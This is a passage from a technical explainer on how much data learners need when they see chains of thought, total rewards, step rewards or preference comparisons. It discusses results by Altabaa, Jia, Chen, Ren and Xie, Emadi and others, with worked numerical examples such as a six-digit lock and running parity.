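| Altabaa and colleagues | *d* / ε | a vote among fitted rules |

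Running 16 or 26 large models for every token would take a lot of compute. Instead, the learner can use the voting rules to generate chains for new prompts, then train a single rule on those chains. With *n* original chains, about *n* log(*nT*) new prompts without answers are enough to keep the same rate.

These bounds describe how the number of examples grows and don't predict how many a real system would need. The constant in the bagging proof is at least 87,000, so with *d* = 5 and 10 percent error, the guarantee applies only with more than four million chains. With larger sets of tokens, the bagging bound can exceed the optimum by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible tokens. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true rule and that the learner can find a rule that fits every chain it draws.

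### How much one chain is worth

No general bound can improve on *d*/ε, because some chains help no more than the answer alone. Other chains reveal a wrong rule after a few examples, even if that rule almost always gets the answer right. *CoT Information*, an earlier paper by Altabaa and colleagues, measures how much more a chain helps than an answer alone.

Let *p* be the fraction of inputs on which a wrong candidate matches the true rule in both chain and answer. The information that a visible chain gives about this candidate is −ln *p*, which is close to 0 if the two rules agree on nearly every input. The CoT information at error ε, written *I*(ε), is the smallest such value among all candidates that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It therefore measures how hard it is to rule out the bad candidate that most often matches the true rule.

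For a finite class of *N* candidates, the number of visible chains needed is at most

(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *I*(ε).

A bad candidate fits one random example with probability at most e to the power −*I*(ε), so it fits *m* independent examples with probability at most e to the power −*m I*(ε). There are at most *N* bad candidates, so with the number of examples in the formula, the chance that any of them fits every example is at most δ.

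Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and each wrong one gives a wrong answer on 1 percent of inputs but differs from the true rule in its chain or answer on half of them. The information per example is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, when only answers are shown, and −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, when chains are shown too. By the formula, ruling out all the wrong candidates with 95 percent confidence takes 986 examples with answers alone, or 15 with chains.

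For infinite classes, Altabaa and colleagues replace ln *N* with a VC dimension, giving a rate of roughly *d*/*I*(ε) instead of *d*/ε. If the class contains the true rule, *I*(ε) is at least ε, so showing the chain cannot make the task harder. This holds because any candidate that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs must differ from the true rule on at least that fraction.

They also prove that a learner cannot do much better than this. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/*I*(ε) chains, the chance that some bad candidate fits everything the learner has seen is at least δ. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this chance is at least 5 percent after four chains or after 298 answers. This bound does not depend on the size of the class. A second bound grows with the number of candidates whose answers clearly differ, and also applies when the chains contain random errors.

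### Testing the prediction

Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on two classes small enough for a computer to check every candidate. The first was finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The answer is whether the machine ends in an accepting state, and the chain is the list of states it passes through. They picked one automaton at random as the true rule. For strings of 10 symbols, the theory predicted that learning the rule perfectly would take about 600 times as many examples from answers alone as from visible chains. In experiments with 500 trials for each sample size, the ratio was between 100 and 1,000.

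The saving grew with the length of the strings, probably because a longer path shows more of the machine's transitions. When the learner saw only the beginning of each path, most of the information came from the first few states, and later ones added less and less. If that also held for human solutions, a teacher could save effort by writing out only the first steps. But this pattern may be specific to automata, where the same few transitions recur.

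The other class consisted of linear thresholds that read the last eight bits and ran for 16 steps. Each weight was −1, 0 or 1, which gives 6,561 possible rules. For the smallest errors, the information was about 0.32 with visible chains, while the smallest error of any wrong rule was about 0.05. For 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 37 chains or about 236 answers, a ratio of about six. The measured ratio was about five.

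In both experiments, the learner listed every candidate and chose at random among those that fitted the data. The results therefore support the theory of how much information the chains contain, but they don't show that gradient descent would use that information equally well.

### When the chain adds nothing

The value of a chain depends on how closely it is tied to the answer. At one extreme, each chain spells out the entire rule, so the information is infinite and a single example is enough. At the other extreme, one part of the rule produces the chain and a separate part produces the answer, with every combination of the two parts allowed. Even perfect knowledge of how the chain arises would then not help the learner predict the answer, and Altabaa and colleagues confirm that seeing the chain gives no advantage.

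Chains can also mislead a learner if no rule in its class can produce them. Suppose one rule in the class gets every answer right, but none can reproduce any of the teacher's chains, perhaps because the teacher uses a method the learner can't represent. Every rule then has a chain error of 100 percent, so a learner can't identify the correct rule by matching chains. A learner that used only the answers would find it.

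Parity lies between these cases. In the 8-bit example, the hidden positions are 1, 4, 5 and 7. The wrong candidate 1, 4, 5 and 8 always gives the same first partial result. Its second partial result and answer differ from the correct ones exactly when bits 7 and 8 differ, which happens for half of all strings. So *p* is one half for this candidate, whether the chain is shown or hidden. It can't be larger for any other candidate, because the answers of two different parities disagree on half of all strings. The CoT information is therefore ln 2, the same as for the answers alone, and the formula gives 11 examples for the 70 candidates with or without the chain.

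The same holds for longer strings, since a learner can always confuse a hidden position with an unused one next to it. Many other wrong subsets differ from the true one in several partial results, so 18 chains were enough for 32 bits, compared with 34 answers. But no measure of information can explain the much larger difference in training time that Wies and colleagues observed on the same task.

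## When a total reward is as informative as step rewards

A record of an attempt with only an outcome reward still contains every step, but not a grade for each one. Jia and colleagues asked how much less data a learner needs when it has those grades. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot make new ones. They prove that total rewards are nearly as good as step rewards when the records cover the individual steps of other policies well, even if they hardly cover those policies' complete trajectories.

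### Why totals seemed inadequate

A learner that sees only total rewards can try to infer the step rewards, but different guesses may fit the same total. Suppose a guess gives one step 0.3 too much and a later step 0.3 too little. The errors cancel in every record that contains both steps, but a policy that takes the first step and avoids the second would look 0.3 better than it is.

The learner also has to judge policies other than the logging policy, which produced the records. A guess that fits the logged totals may be far off on trajectories that the logging policy rarely produces. Theorists measure this mismatch by coverage, also called concentrability, and use two versions of it:

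- state-action coverage: the largest value of P(new policy reaches *s* and takes *a*) / P(logging policy reaches *s* and takes *a*), over all steps, states *s* and actions *a*
- trajectory coverage: the largest value of P(new policy produces τ) / P(logging policy produces τ), over all trajectories τ

Despite the name, a large number means that the records cover the new policy poorly.

Suppose an attempt has 20 steps and the state records only the step number. Each step offers two actions. The logging policy picks either with probability 1/2, and the new policy always takes the first. The new policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take the first action at each step, so the state-action coverage is 2. The new policy always produces the same trajectory, which the logging policy produces with probability 1/2²⁰, so the trajectory coverage is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. With 40 steps, the state-action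 coverage would still be 2, but the trajectory coverage would be about a trillion.

With step rewards, the learner can judge the new policy without seeing its complete trajectory. At each step, about half the records show the action the new policy would take, so the learner can average the rewards in those records and then add up the averages across steps. With totals, the learner might seem to need records of the complete trajectory, and only about one record in a million contains it.

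### Filling in the missing grades

Jia and colleagues define the total reward as the sum of the step rewards. They assume that each step reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the total lies between 0 and 1. In *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give examples of quantities that add up this way, such as the energy a car uses on a drive or the distance a robot runs. A final-answer checker also fits these assumptions if the last state contains everything the checker needs, such as the input string in the parity task.

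The learner starts with a known class of candidate reward functions. It picks the candidate *r* whose step rewards best reproduce the recorded totals, by making the sum over all records of

(*r*(s₁, a₁) + … + *r*(s_H, a_H) − *R*)²

as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares, applied to whole trajectories.

The full method splits the records into two halves. The learner fits the rewards on the first half and uses them to grade every step in the second. Any offline algorithm that expects step rewards can then run unchanged on the graded half.

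*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) had already used least squares to estimate step rewards from the total rewards of past trajectories. Xu and colleagues applied the idea to fixed datasets, with a method that lowers its estimates where the fitted rewards are uncertain. They proved guarantees for very wide two-layer neural networks and for linear models. Jia and colleagues' version works with any suitable class of rewards and leaves the choice of the final algorithm open.

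In the 20-step example, the learner has to fit 40 rewards, one for each of the two actions at each step. The totals can't determine them all, because adding 0.01 to both rewards at step 1 and subtracting 0.01 from both at step 2 leaves every total unchanged. The totals depend on only 21 numbers: the total for taking the first action every time, and the change in the total from switching to the second action at each of the 20 steps.

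Each record gives one linear equation in these 21 numbers. If the totals are exact, 21 random records are nearly always enough to solve for all the unknowns, and the learner can then compute the value of every policy. Those records almost certainly don't include the new policy's own trajectory. The fitted rewards may be wrong at every step and still rank all policies correctly.

### The error bound

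Let *J*(π) be the average total that policy π earns, and let *Ĵ*(π) be the average computed from the fitted rewards. Suppose there are *n* records and *N* candidate reward functions, including the true one. Jia and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≤ *c* · √(*H*³ · *C*(π) · ln(*N*/δ) / *n*),

where *C*(π) is the state-action coverage and *c* is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many records, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many if the coverage stays the same. Trajectory coverage does not appear in the bound.

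For both the chosen policy and the best policy, the value under the fitted rewards differs from the true value by at most the bound. So if the offline algorithm comes within ε of the best value under the fitted rewards, the true value of the policy it chooses is within ε plus twice the bound of the best true value.

The records must cover every policy that the algorithm might choose, because it may choose one that looks good only where the data are sparse. Jia and colleagues also give a more cautious method that needs good coverage of only the best policy. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the records nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then scores each policy by its worst result under any of these models and picks the policy with the highest score. A policy that reaches poorly recorded states usually does badly under at least one of the models.

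Even with step rewards, any learner needs on the order of *C*/ε² records in the worst case, and the number needed by standard methods such as fitted Q-iteration grows similarly. The amount of data required therefore depends on coverage and accuracy in the same way for totals as for step rewards, and any disadvantage of totals is limited to powers of *H*.

### Why large errors can't keep cancelling

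The proof has to rule out a fit that matches the logged totals only because large errors cancel. Suppose every attempt passes through a state X halfway, by one of two routes. The fitted rewards total 0.3 too much on route A and 0.3 too little on route B. Two continuations follow X, and the fitted total is 0.3 too high for one and 0.3 too low for the other. The errors would cancel in every record if route A always led to the underestimated continuation and route B to the overestimated one.

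But by the Markov property, the logging policy chooses its next action from the current state alone, so it behaves the same way at X whichever route it took. If the routes and continuations are all equally likely, such a fit is 0.6 too high on a quarter of the records and 0.6 too low on another quarter. Least squares would rule it out once there are enough records.

Errors can still cancel if both routes are 0.3 too high and both continuations are 0.3 too low. This is harmless because any policy that passes through X incurs both errors. Cancellation is harmful only when what happens after a state depends on what happened before it, which the Markov property rules out.

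Jia and colleagues turn this into what they call the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let *f*(τ) be the fitted total minus the true total on trajectory τ. The lemma bounds its average square under the new policy:

average of *f*(τ)² under the new policy ≤ 7,425 · *H*³ · *C* · average of *f*(τ)² under the logging policy.

In the proof, a state is good if the errors before it almost always add up to nearly the same value, and the errors after it to nearly the opposite value. Any other state is bad, and would often produce a large error in the total. So if the fit is accurate, the logging policy can visit bad states only rarely, and the new policy visits them at most *C* times as often. A similar argument covers the transitions between states.

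With high probability, then, the new policy visits only good states. At each of them, the sum of the errors so far must stay close to a fixed value. The sum starts at zero, and by the end it can have drifted by only a small amount per step. The factor *H*³ arises because the policy could visit a bad state at any of *H* steps, which contributes a factor of *H*, and the drift grows in proportion to *H*, so its square contributes *H*².

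In the coin-flip example, the lemma improves on the simple argument it replaces only from 29 steps on. At 20 steps, its factor is 118.8 million, while trajectory coverage alone gives a better factor of 1,048,576. At 100 steps, the lemma's factor is about 1.5 × 10¹⁰, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ for trajectory coverage alone.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a shorter proof and a much smaller factor:

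(average of *f*(τ) under the new policy)² ≤ (1 + χ²₁ + … + χ²_H) · average of *f*(τ)² under the logging policy.

Here χ²ₕ is one less than the average ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step *h*, averaged over what the new policy does. The factor is at most *H* times the state-action coverage. In the example, the ratio is always 2, so each χ²ₕ is 1 and the factor is 21. The factor can't be any smaller, because some errors of this kind reach it exactly.

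Suppose the fitted totals are typically off by 0.01 on the logged trajectories. The improved lemma then limits the error in the new policy's value to 0.01 · √21, or about 0.046. The argument from trajectory coverage allows an error of up to 10.24, which is useless because the totals lie between 0 and 1.

These guarantees are still very loose. If each of the 40 rewards in the example is either 0 or 0.05, there are about a trillion candidates. With the constants in Jia and colleagues' proof, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence requires about six trillion records. Yuan and colleagues' lemma reduces this to about 1.1 million, but 21 records with exact totals are usually enough.

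### The price of longer attempts

The extra powers of *H* for totals can matter for long attempts, although the published abstract of Jia and colleagues does not mention them. When each step can earn up to 1, so that totals can reach *H*, the error of their cautious method grows with the square root of *H*⁵. The error of the step-reward method it adapts grows only with the square root of *H*². At these rates, their method needs *H*³ times as many records to reach the same error, which is 8,000 times as many for 20 steps. Jia and colleagues suspected that their lemma was responsible and left the question open.

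Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many records are needed to learn from total rewards. In their setting, each step again earns up to 1, and the recorded total may be noisy as long as it is right on average. Their method fits the step rewards and the value of the policy together, and uses cautious estimates to evaluate policies. It needs about *H*⁴*C*/ε² records, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no method can improve on *H*⁴/ε² when the coverage is 2.

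Their hard case is a chain like the one in the example, with one state per step and two actions. A rough calculation gives the same power of *H*. To lose at most ε overall, the learner can lose only about ε/*H* at each step, so it has to detect differences of that size between the two actions. Noise in the total can be as large as *H*, and averaging it out enough to see a difference of ε/*H* takes about (*H* ÷ (ε/*H*))² = *H*⁴/ε² records. With exact totals, the same chain would need only about *H* + 1 records.

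The known lower bound for step rewards is *H*³/ε² records, so Ren and Xie conclude that learning from totals takes *H* times as many, or 20 times as many for 20 steps. This compares the worst cases for totals and for step rewards, which are different problems. On the chain, the noise in each step reward is at most about 1, so step rewards need only about *H*²/ε² records and the gap is larger.

### Learning from comparisons

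People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each one a score. Jia and colleagues extend their result to such preference data using the Bradley–Terry model, in which attempt τ beats attempt τ′ with probability

e^*R*(τ) / (e^*R*(τ) + e^*R*(τ′)).

The learner picks the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, instead of using least squares. Comparisons only give the differences between totals, but those are enough to choose a policy, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change their ranking.

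The proof joins the two attempts into one of length 2*H* and reverses the sign of the rewards in the second half. The total of the joined attempt is then the difference between the original totals, so the same lemma applies. The error again depends on state-action coverage, but has an extra factor of *V* · e²ⱽ, where *V* is the largest possible total. The factor is about 7 for *V* = 1 and about 5 billion for *V* = 10. If one attempt is far better than the other, it wins almost every time, so the comparison gives little information about how much better it is.

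The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Earlier bounds for DPO depended on trajectory coverage, while the bound from Jia and colleagues uses state-action coverage instead. Their theorem still assumes a limit on how much more or less likely any policy in the class can make a whole trajectory. So trajectory coverage must be finite, but it no longer multiplies the amount of data needed.

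### When the state is the whole text

A language model can read everything it has written before choosing the next token, so Yuan and colleagues define its state as the prompt followed by all the tokens so far. Under this definition, two texts that begin differently never reach the same state.

Suppose the two actions in the 20-step example are two possible tokens, and the state is the text so far. The new policy always writes the first of the two. The logging policy has written the same text with probability 1/2 after one step, 1/4 after two steps, and 1/1,048,576 after 20 steps. The state-action coverage is therefore 1,048,576, the same as the trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two are essentially the same for language models at the token level.

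| | State is the step number | State is the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| State-action coverage | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| Trajectory coverage | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Error factor from Yuan and colleagues | 21 | 2,097,131 |
| Error factor from Jia and colleagues | 118.8 million | 6.2 × 10¹³ |

The policies and the recorded choices are the same in both columns, but the learner has to consider more reward functions in the second. When the state is only the step number, the reward for the last token cannot depend on the earlier tokens. When the state is the whole text, a candidate reward function may give 1 to the single 20-token text that the new policy writes and 0 to every other text. That text has only about a 9 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 records. If it doesn't appear, the learner cannot tell this candidate apart from one that never gives any reward.

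Step rewards would not solve this problem, because a text that never appears in the records has no grade for its last token either. The theorem still holds, and totals are still at most polynomially worse than step rewards. But the guarantees for both totals and step rewards can now require a number of records that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

The guarantee remains useful if the new policy stays close to the logging policy. If the logging policy had written the first token with probability 0.95 at each step, the coverage over 20 steps would be only 2.8. The two policies must be much closer for long texts. Over 1,000 tokens, a probability of 0.95 gives a coverage of about 2 × 10²², and the probability must be 0.999 to keep the coverage near 2.7.

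Knowing more about the reward can also help. The state-action coverage in the table allows for every possible reward function, including many the learner may be able to rule out. Ren and Xie point out that theorists can replace the usual ratio with a measure that includes only the functions in the relevant class. If every candidate reward function depends only on the step number and the latest token, the factor of 21 still applies, even though the state now includes the whole text.

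A shorter description of the state may work too. When a model writes running parities, the input string, the step number and the latest result are enough to determine the next correct bit. Texts that agree on these three can count as one state, provided the logging policy also depends only on them. A real language model may not meet this condition, because its choice of words can depend on anything earlier in the text. Jia and colleagues expect their bounds to be more useful in fields such as robotics, where a robot can reach the same state in many ways.

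### What else the theorem assumes

The learner must know a class of reward functions that contains the true one. The bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the class, so even a class of a trillion candidates is manageable. But if the true reward lies outside the class, the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that rewards add up. Ren and Xie prove that if an attempt counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with *H*, even with a state-action coverage of 2.

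The theorem does not limit computing time, and finding the best candidate reward function can be very hard. For example, if the records are attempts at the 32-bit parity task and a checker has graded only the final bit, there is one candidate for each possible hidden subset. Fitting the reward then means identifying the subset, which gradient descent fails to do from answer-only labels. The offline algorithm that runs on the completed records may also need a lot of computing time.

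Finally, the records must be independent attempts by a fixed logging policy. Jia and colleagues leave open how to fill in rewards when the learner gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting the rewards first and then exploring with them can fail, because the learner may get stuck where it collects no useful data.

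## When a total reward is far less informative

A lock with a six-digit code can take a million guesses to open if it shows only whether the whole code is right. If it shows how many digits are right, 55 guesses are always enough, and if it marks each digit as right or wrong, 10 are enough.

If the guesser is told only how many digits are correct, they enter 000000 and then change the first digit to 1, 2 and so on. The count rises when they reach the right digit, or falls at the first change if the right digit was 0. Repeating this for each position takes at most 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 guesses. If every digit is marked right or wrong, the guesser can test all six positions at once by entering 000000, 111111 and so on up to 888888. Any position still not marked correct must hold a 9, so the tenth guess opens the lock.

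### A pass mark is not a sum

The count is the sum of the step rewards, with 1 for each correct digit. Replacing the step rewards with their sum makes the search less than six times longer. This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues for fixed datasets, in which learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards.

The pass mark is the product of the six digit marks, so it is 1 only if all of them are 1. A guess with five correct digits gets a 0, the same as a guess with none. Marking each digit therefore adds information that the pass mark doesn't contain.

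The theorem still covers a pass mark if every digit before the last earns 0, but those step rewards don't help the guesser, who may still need a million guesses. So the theorem doesn't show that a pass mark is nearly as useful as marking each digit right or wrong.

Discussions of language models often make that comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as a pass mark for the final answer and a process reward as the sum of the scores for individual steps. The two can differ widely for the same model. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99 percent of the time. On average, 99 steps are right, but only 37 percent of attempts get every step right. In a small test on 50 language-model solutions to grade-school problems, 16 percent had a step score of at least 0.8 out of 1 but a wrong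 final answer.

Feedback can also fall between the two extremes. If the lock gives one pass mark for each half of the code, the guesser can search both halves at the same time and needs at most 1,000 guesses. With a pass mark for each pair of digits, 100 are enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies feedback that gives each segment of an attempt either a sum or a pass mark. The paper also notes that with pass marks on whole attempts, the policy most likely to pass may have to take earlier steps into account as well as the current state, which makes it harder to compute.

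### Learning by exploring

The person at the lock chooses what to try next, whereas the learner in Jia and colleagues' theorem has only a fixed set of records. Chen and colleagues studied learners that gather their own data and see only the total reward of each attempt. Such a learner has no logging policy whose coverage theorists could measure, so they use the best coverage that any set of records could provide. This is the coverability:

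*C* = the smallest possible value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio P(policy reaches *s* and takes *a*) / μ(*s*, *a*).

Here μ assigns a probability to every state-action pair at each step, and the largest ratio is over all steps, pairs and policies in the learner's class. Coverability therefore depends on the environment and the policy class, not on the data collected so far.

For the lock, suppose the state records only the position of the next digit. If a distribution gives each digit a probability of 1/10, no policy can choose a digit with more than 10 times that probability, so the coverability is 10. If the state contains all the digits entered so far, the last step has a million pairs of state and action, and the coverability is a million. The position is enough to describe the rewards that add up to the count, because whether a digit is right depends only on its position.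 For the pass mark, the state must contain all the earlier digits, because the reward for the last digit depends on the other five.

The learner starts with two classes of candidates. One contains reward functions *R*, and the other contains value functions *Q*. A value function predicts the total reward still to come if the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. In each round, the algorithm chooses the pair (*Q*, *R*) with the highest score:

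λ × (the best total that *Q* predicts from the start) − (error of *R*) − (mismatch between *Q* and *R*).

The error of *R* is its squared error on the recorded totals, as before. The mismatch measures how far *Q* departs from the rule that an action's value equals its reward plus the best value available in the next state. The number λ sets the weight given to the prediction.

This makes the learner optimistic, since it prefers the explanation that predicts the highest reward among those that fit the data about equally well. If that prediction is correct, the policy that *Q* recommends is good. Otherwise, following the policy produces data that count against the explanation.

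To collect the data, the learner follows the recommended policy for one step and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which may always take the same action. In further attempts it switches after two steps, three steps and so on up to *H*. Since every attempt switches to the same reference policy, comparing attempts that switch one step apart shows how much that step changes the total. After the last round, the learner outputs a policy chosen at random from those it has followed.

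Chen and colleagues prove that this takes at most about

*C* · *D* · *H*³ / ε²

attempts to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithms. Totals lie between 0 and 1, and *D* measures the size of the candidate classes, much as the logarithm of the number of candidates does for finite ones. If the coverability stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight. The bound for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards is smaller by a factor of about *H*. When the coverability is small, then, exploring with totals costs only moderately more than exploring with step rewards.

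The theorem assumes that the classes contain the true rewards and the true value function, and that a helper class contains the result of updating any candidate value function by one step under any candidate reward. Small coverability is not enough without assumptions like these. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for learners that are given only a class of policies, even if they can sample what follows any action in any state. The hard cases in the proof resemble the lock with a pass mark, because the learner finds out very little until it can complete the correct sequence.

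Finding the highest-scoring pair may take far too much computing time. Chen and colleagues give a simpler method for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The reward for a step then equals the value of the action minus the best value in the next state, so the value function alone predicts every total, and the learner needs neither a class of rewards nor the helper class. The learner makes one attempt per round, but the bound grows with *H*⁴ instead of *H*³. Writing text is deterministic, but treating the whole text as the state can make the coverability exponentially large. These guarantees also don't apply to the usual policy-gradient training of language models, which works differently.

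### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

With a fixed dataset, a learner can fit the step rewards once and then run a standard algorithm on the completed records. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that explores may never find the best policy if it refits its rewards after each attempt and then explores as if they were correct. Their example has two steps, two actions and two candidate reward functions.

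| | True rewards | Rival candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, either action | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Step 2, action A | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Step 2, action B | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Total with A at step 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total with B at step 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If the learner takes B at the second step, it sees a total of 0.39, which both candidates predict. Suppose it breaks the tie in favour of the rival. Under the rival, B is better than A, so the learner takes B again and sees 0.39 again. It never tries A, the only action that could show that the rival is wrong, and it loses 0.01 on every attempt.

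An optimistic exploration method does not help this learner, because it is optimistic only about the values and takes the fitted rewards as given. In the example, B is still the best choice under the value function that predicts the highest value. After the data rule out that function, B is also the best choice under the one that matches the rival's rewards.

The joint method keeps both reward functions as candidates. Both fit all the records, but the true rewards predict a total of 0.40 and the rival predicts only 0.39. With enough data to rule out the value functions that predict more than the rewards can produce, the optimistic learner chooses the true rewards and tries A. The total of 0.40 then rules out the rival. With step rewards the problem would not arise, because the 0.20 at the first step would rule out the rival on the first attempt.

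### A sum that cancels the signal

Fitting rewards and values together cannot recover information missing from the total. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps that is easy to learn from step rewards but exponentially hard to learn from totals. The total in this problem is the sum of the step rewards, unlike the pass mark on the lock.

The learner chooses from a list of vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, one of which is secretly the best. Let *x* be the similarity (inner product) between the chosen vector and the secret one. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The list is built so that any two different vectors have a similarity of at most 2/3. The average rewards are

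- step 1: (1 + *x* + max(0, *x* − 2/3)) / 3
- step 2: (1 − *x*) / 3

The second reward depends only on the vector chosen at the first step. Adding the two rewards cancels *x* everywhere except in the last term, so the total is

(2 + max(0, *x* − 2/3)) / 3.

| Similarity *x* | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the secret vector) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

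Every wrong vector has the same average total, however close it is to the secret one. The learner therefore has to test the vectors one by one, like someone guessing the combination of a lock that shows only whether it opened. Theorists call a problem with this kind of reward a ReLU bandit. A bandit problem has one decision per attempt, and the ReLU is the term max(0, *x* − 2/3).

With step rewards, the learner can compute the similarity *x* from each attempt as 1 minus three times the second reward. If the rewards were exact, *d* suitable vectors would give *d* linear equations, enough to solve for all *d* coordinates of the secret vector. With random noise, about *d*²/ε² attempts are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million attempts.

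The proof guarantees a list of about 1.5 to the power *d*/2 vectors, and a learner that sees only totals needs at least on the order of that many attempts. That is about 640 million for *d* = 100. For *d* = 20 it is only 57, few enough to test one by one, so the gap is large only in high dimensions.

This counterexample is consistent with the positive results for totals, which measure difficulty by coverage. Each vector leads to its own state at the second step, so the coverability equals the number of vectors. The bound for Chen and colleagues' algorithm is therefore exponential here too. No set of records could cover all the vectors well either.

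The learner with step rewards succeeds despite this poor coverage because the rewards have a simple structure, and the result for one vector gives information about all the others. Adding the rewards removes that structure. Earlier guarantees for learning from totals often assumed linear rewards, whose sum is also linear. In the counterexample, one slight bend in an otherwise linear reward makes the same approach fail.

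### How the trace of an early error fades

Information about a step can also disappear gradually on the way to the outcome. One example is a running parity in which each new result has a 5 percent chance of flipping by mistake, like the noisy chains that Joshi and colleagues studied. An early wrong result leads to a wrong answer unless an odd number of later flips corrects it.

When *k* steps remain, the final answer is right with probability (1 + 0.9ᵏ)/2 if the current result is right and (1 − 0.9ᵏ)/2 if it is wrong. These probabilities are 56.1 and 43.9 percent with 20 steps left, and 50.3 and 49.7 percent with 50 steps left. Detecting a difference of δ between them takes on the order of 1/δ² attempts, which is about 70 with 20 steps left and about 38,000 with 50.

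Emadi proves a general bound of this form. Let Δ² measure how clearly a good and a bad version of step *t* differ immediately afterwards, in terms of a standard statistical distance (the chi-squared divergence). Let η be the largest fraction of this distance that can survive one further step. By the time of the outcome, at most η to the power *H* − *t* times Δ² is left. Telling the two versions apart from outcomes alone therefore takes at least on the order of

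1 / (η^(*H* − *t*) · Δ²)

attempts. In the parity example, η is 0.9², or 0.81.

For a given number of attempts *n*, Emadi calls the greatest distance from the outcome at which a step might still be judged the critical horizon. It is about

ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η).

With a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, the critical horizon is about 109 steps for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. More attempts extend it slowly. For η = 0.9, doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps.

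Sampling many continuations of the same partial solution reduces the noise but does not make the difference larger. Emadi adds that correlation between the continuations' outcomes limits this reduction. At a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations reduce the noise only about as much as five independent ones would. This limit matters when a learner averages over many problems, but for a single partial solution, a learner can keep improving its estimate by sampling continuations independently.

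### Checking every few steps

If someone checks the running result after every *k* steps, an error passes through at most *k* steps before it affects a check or the outcome. The table shows this for a 60-step parity chain with 5 percent flips and an error at the start.

| Checks before the outcome | Longest distance to a check or the outcome | Attempts needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 310,000 |
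| one, halfway | 30 | 560 |
| two, every 20 steps | 20 | 70 |
| five, every 10 steps | 10 | 8 |

Halving the distance between checks reduces the number of attempts needed to about its square root, so the first few checks save the most attempts. Emadi proves that for the number of attempts to grow only polynomially with the chain length *H*, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to *H*/log *H*, which is nearly as fast as *H*.

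If information fades equally fast everywhere, evenly spaced checks minimise the longest stretch without a check. In simulations of a 20-step process, three evenly spaced checks gave a worst-case error 40 to 47 percent lower than other arrangements. Where steps blur the signal more, the checks should be closer together. In Emadi's example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the early contacts are much less predictable than the later ones, so the best place for a single check is after contact 16.

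The check has to show whether the result so far is right. A correct step can start from a wrong result, so a label that confirms only that step 20 followed correctly from step 19 would miss an error at step 12. Emadi defines labels at every *k*-th step to cover only whether those steps are valid, but the theorems on spacing assume a check on the state the process has reached.

These theorems are also mostly lower bounds, showing that widely spaced checks require many attempts. The only case where Emadi proves that this many attempts are enough is a simple test between two possibilities. The simulations agree closely with the theory, as expected, because the simulated processes were built to satisfy its assumptions.

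How much the bound matters in practice depends on η. If later steps neither make new errors nor repair old ones, η can be 1 and the signal does not fade. A more reliable solver can therefore learn from outcomes over longer chains.

The bound also applies only to tests that use nothing but the outcomes, although the learner in Emadi's model sees every intermediate state. Suppose a factory records the quality grade of each item after every stage. From these records, an analyst can estimate how often each grade leads to each grade at the next stage, and which final grades pass inspection. The analyst can then combine these estimates to calculate the effect of an early grade, without having to detect that small effect in the final results. Emadi says Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply to such long processes because coverage worsens exponentially with length. That can happen when the state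 is a whole text, but it does not follow merely from the fading influence of early states, since every grade in the factory may be common at every stage.

The analyst's shortcut works only if the learner can recognise the states. In the parity task, a learner that doesn't know the hidden positions cannot tell whether a partial result is right, so it has no grades to record.

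## When reinforcement learning finds the steps from final answers alone

A learner told only whether its final answer is correct can still discover the right steps if taking them makes a correct answer more likely. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, state this as an exact rule for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker scores only the final answer. The rule explains why training finds the steps of some problems quickly, needs an enormous number of attempts for others, and sometimes settles on the wrong steps.

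### Choosing among known skills

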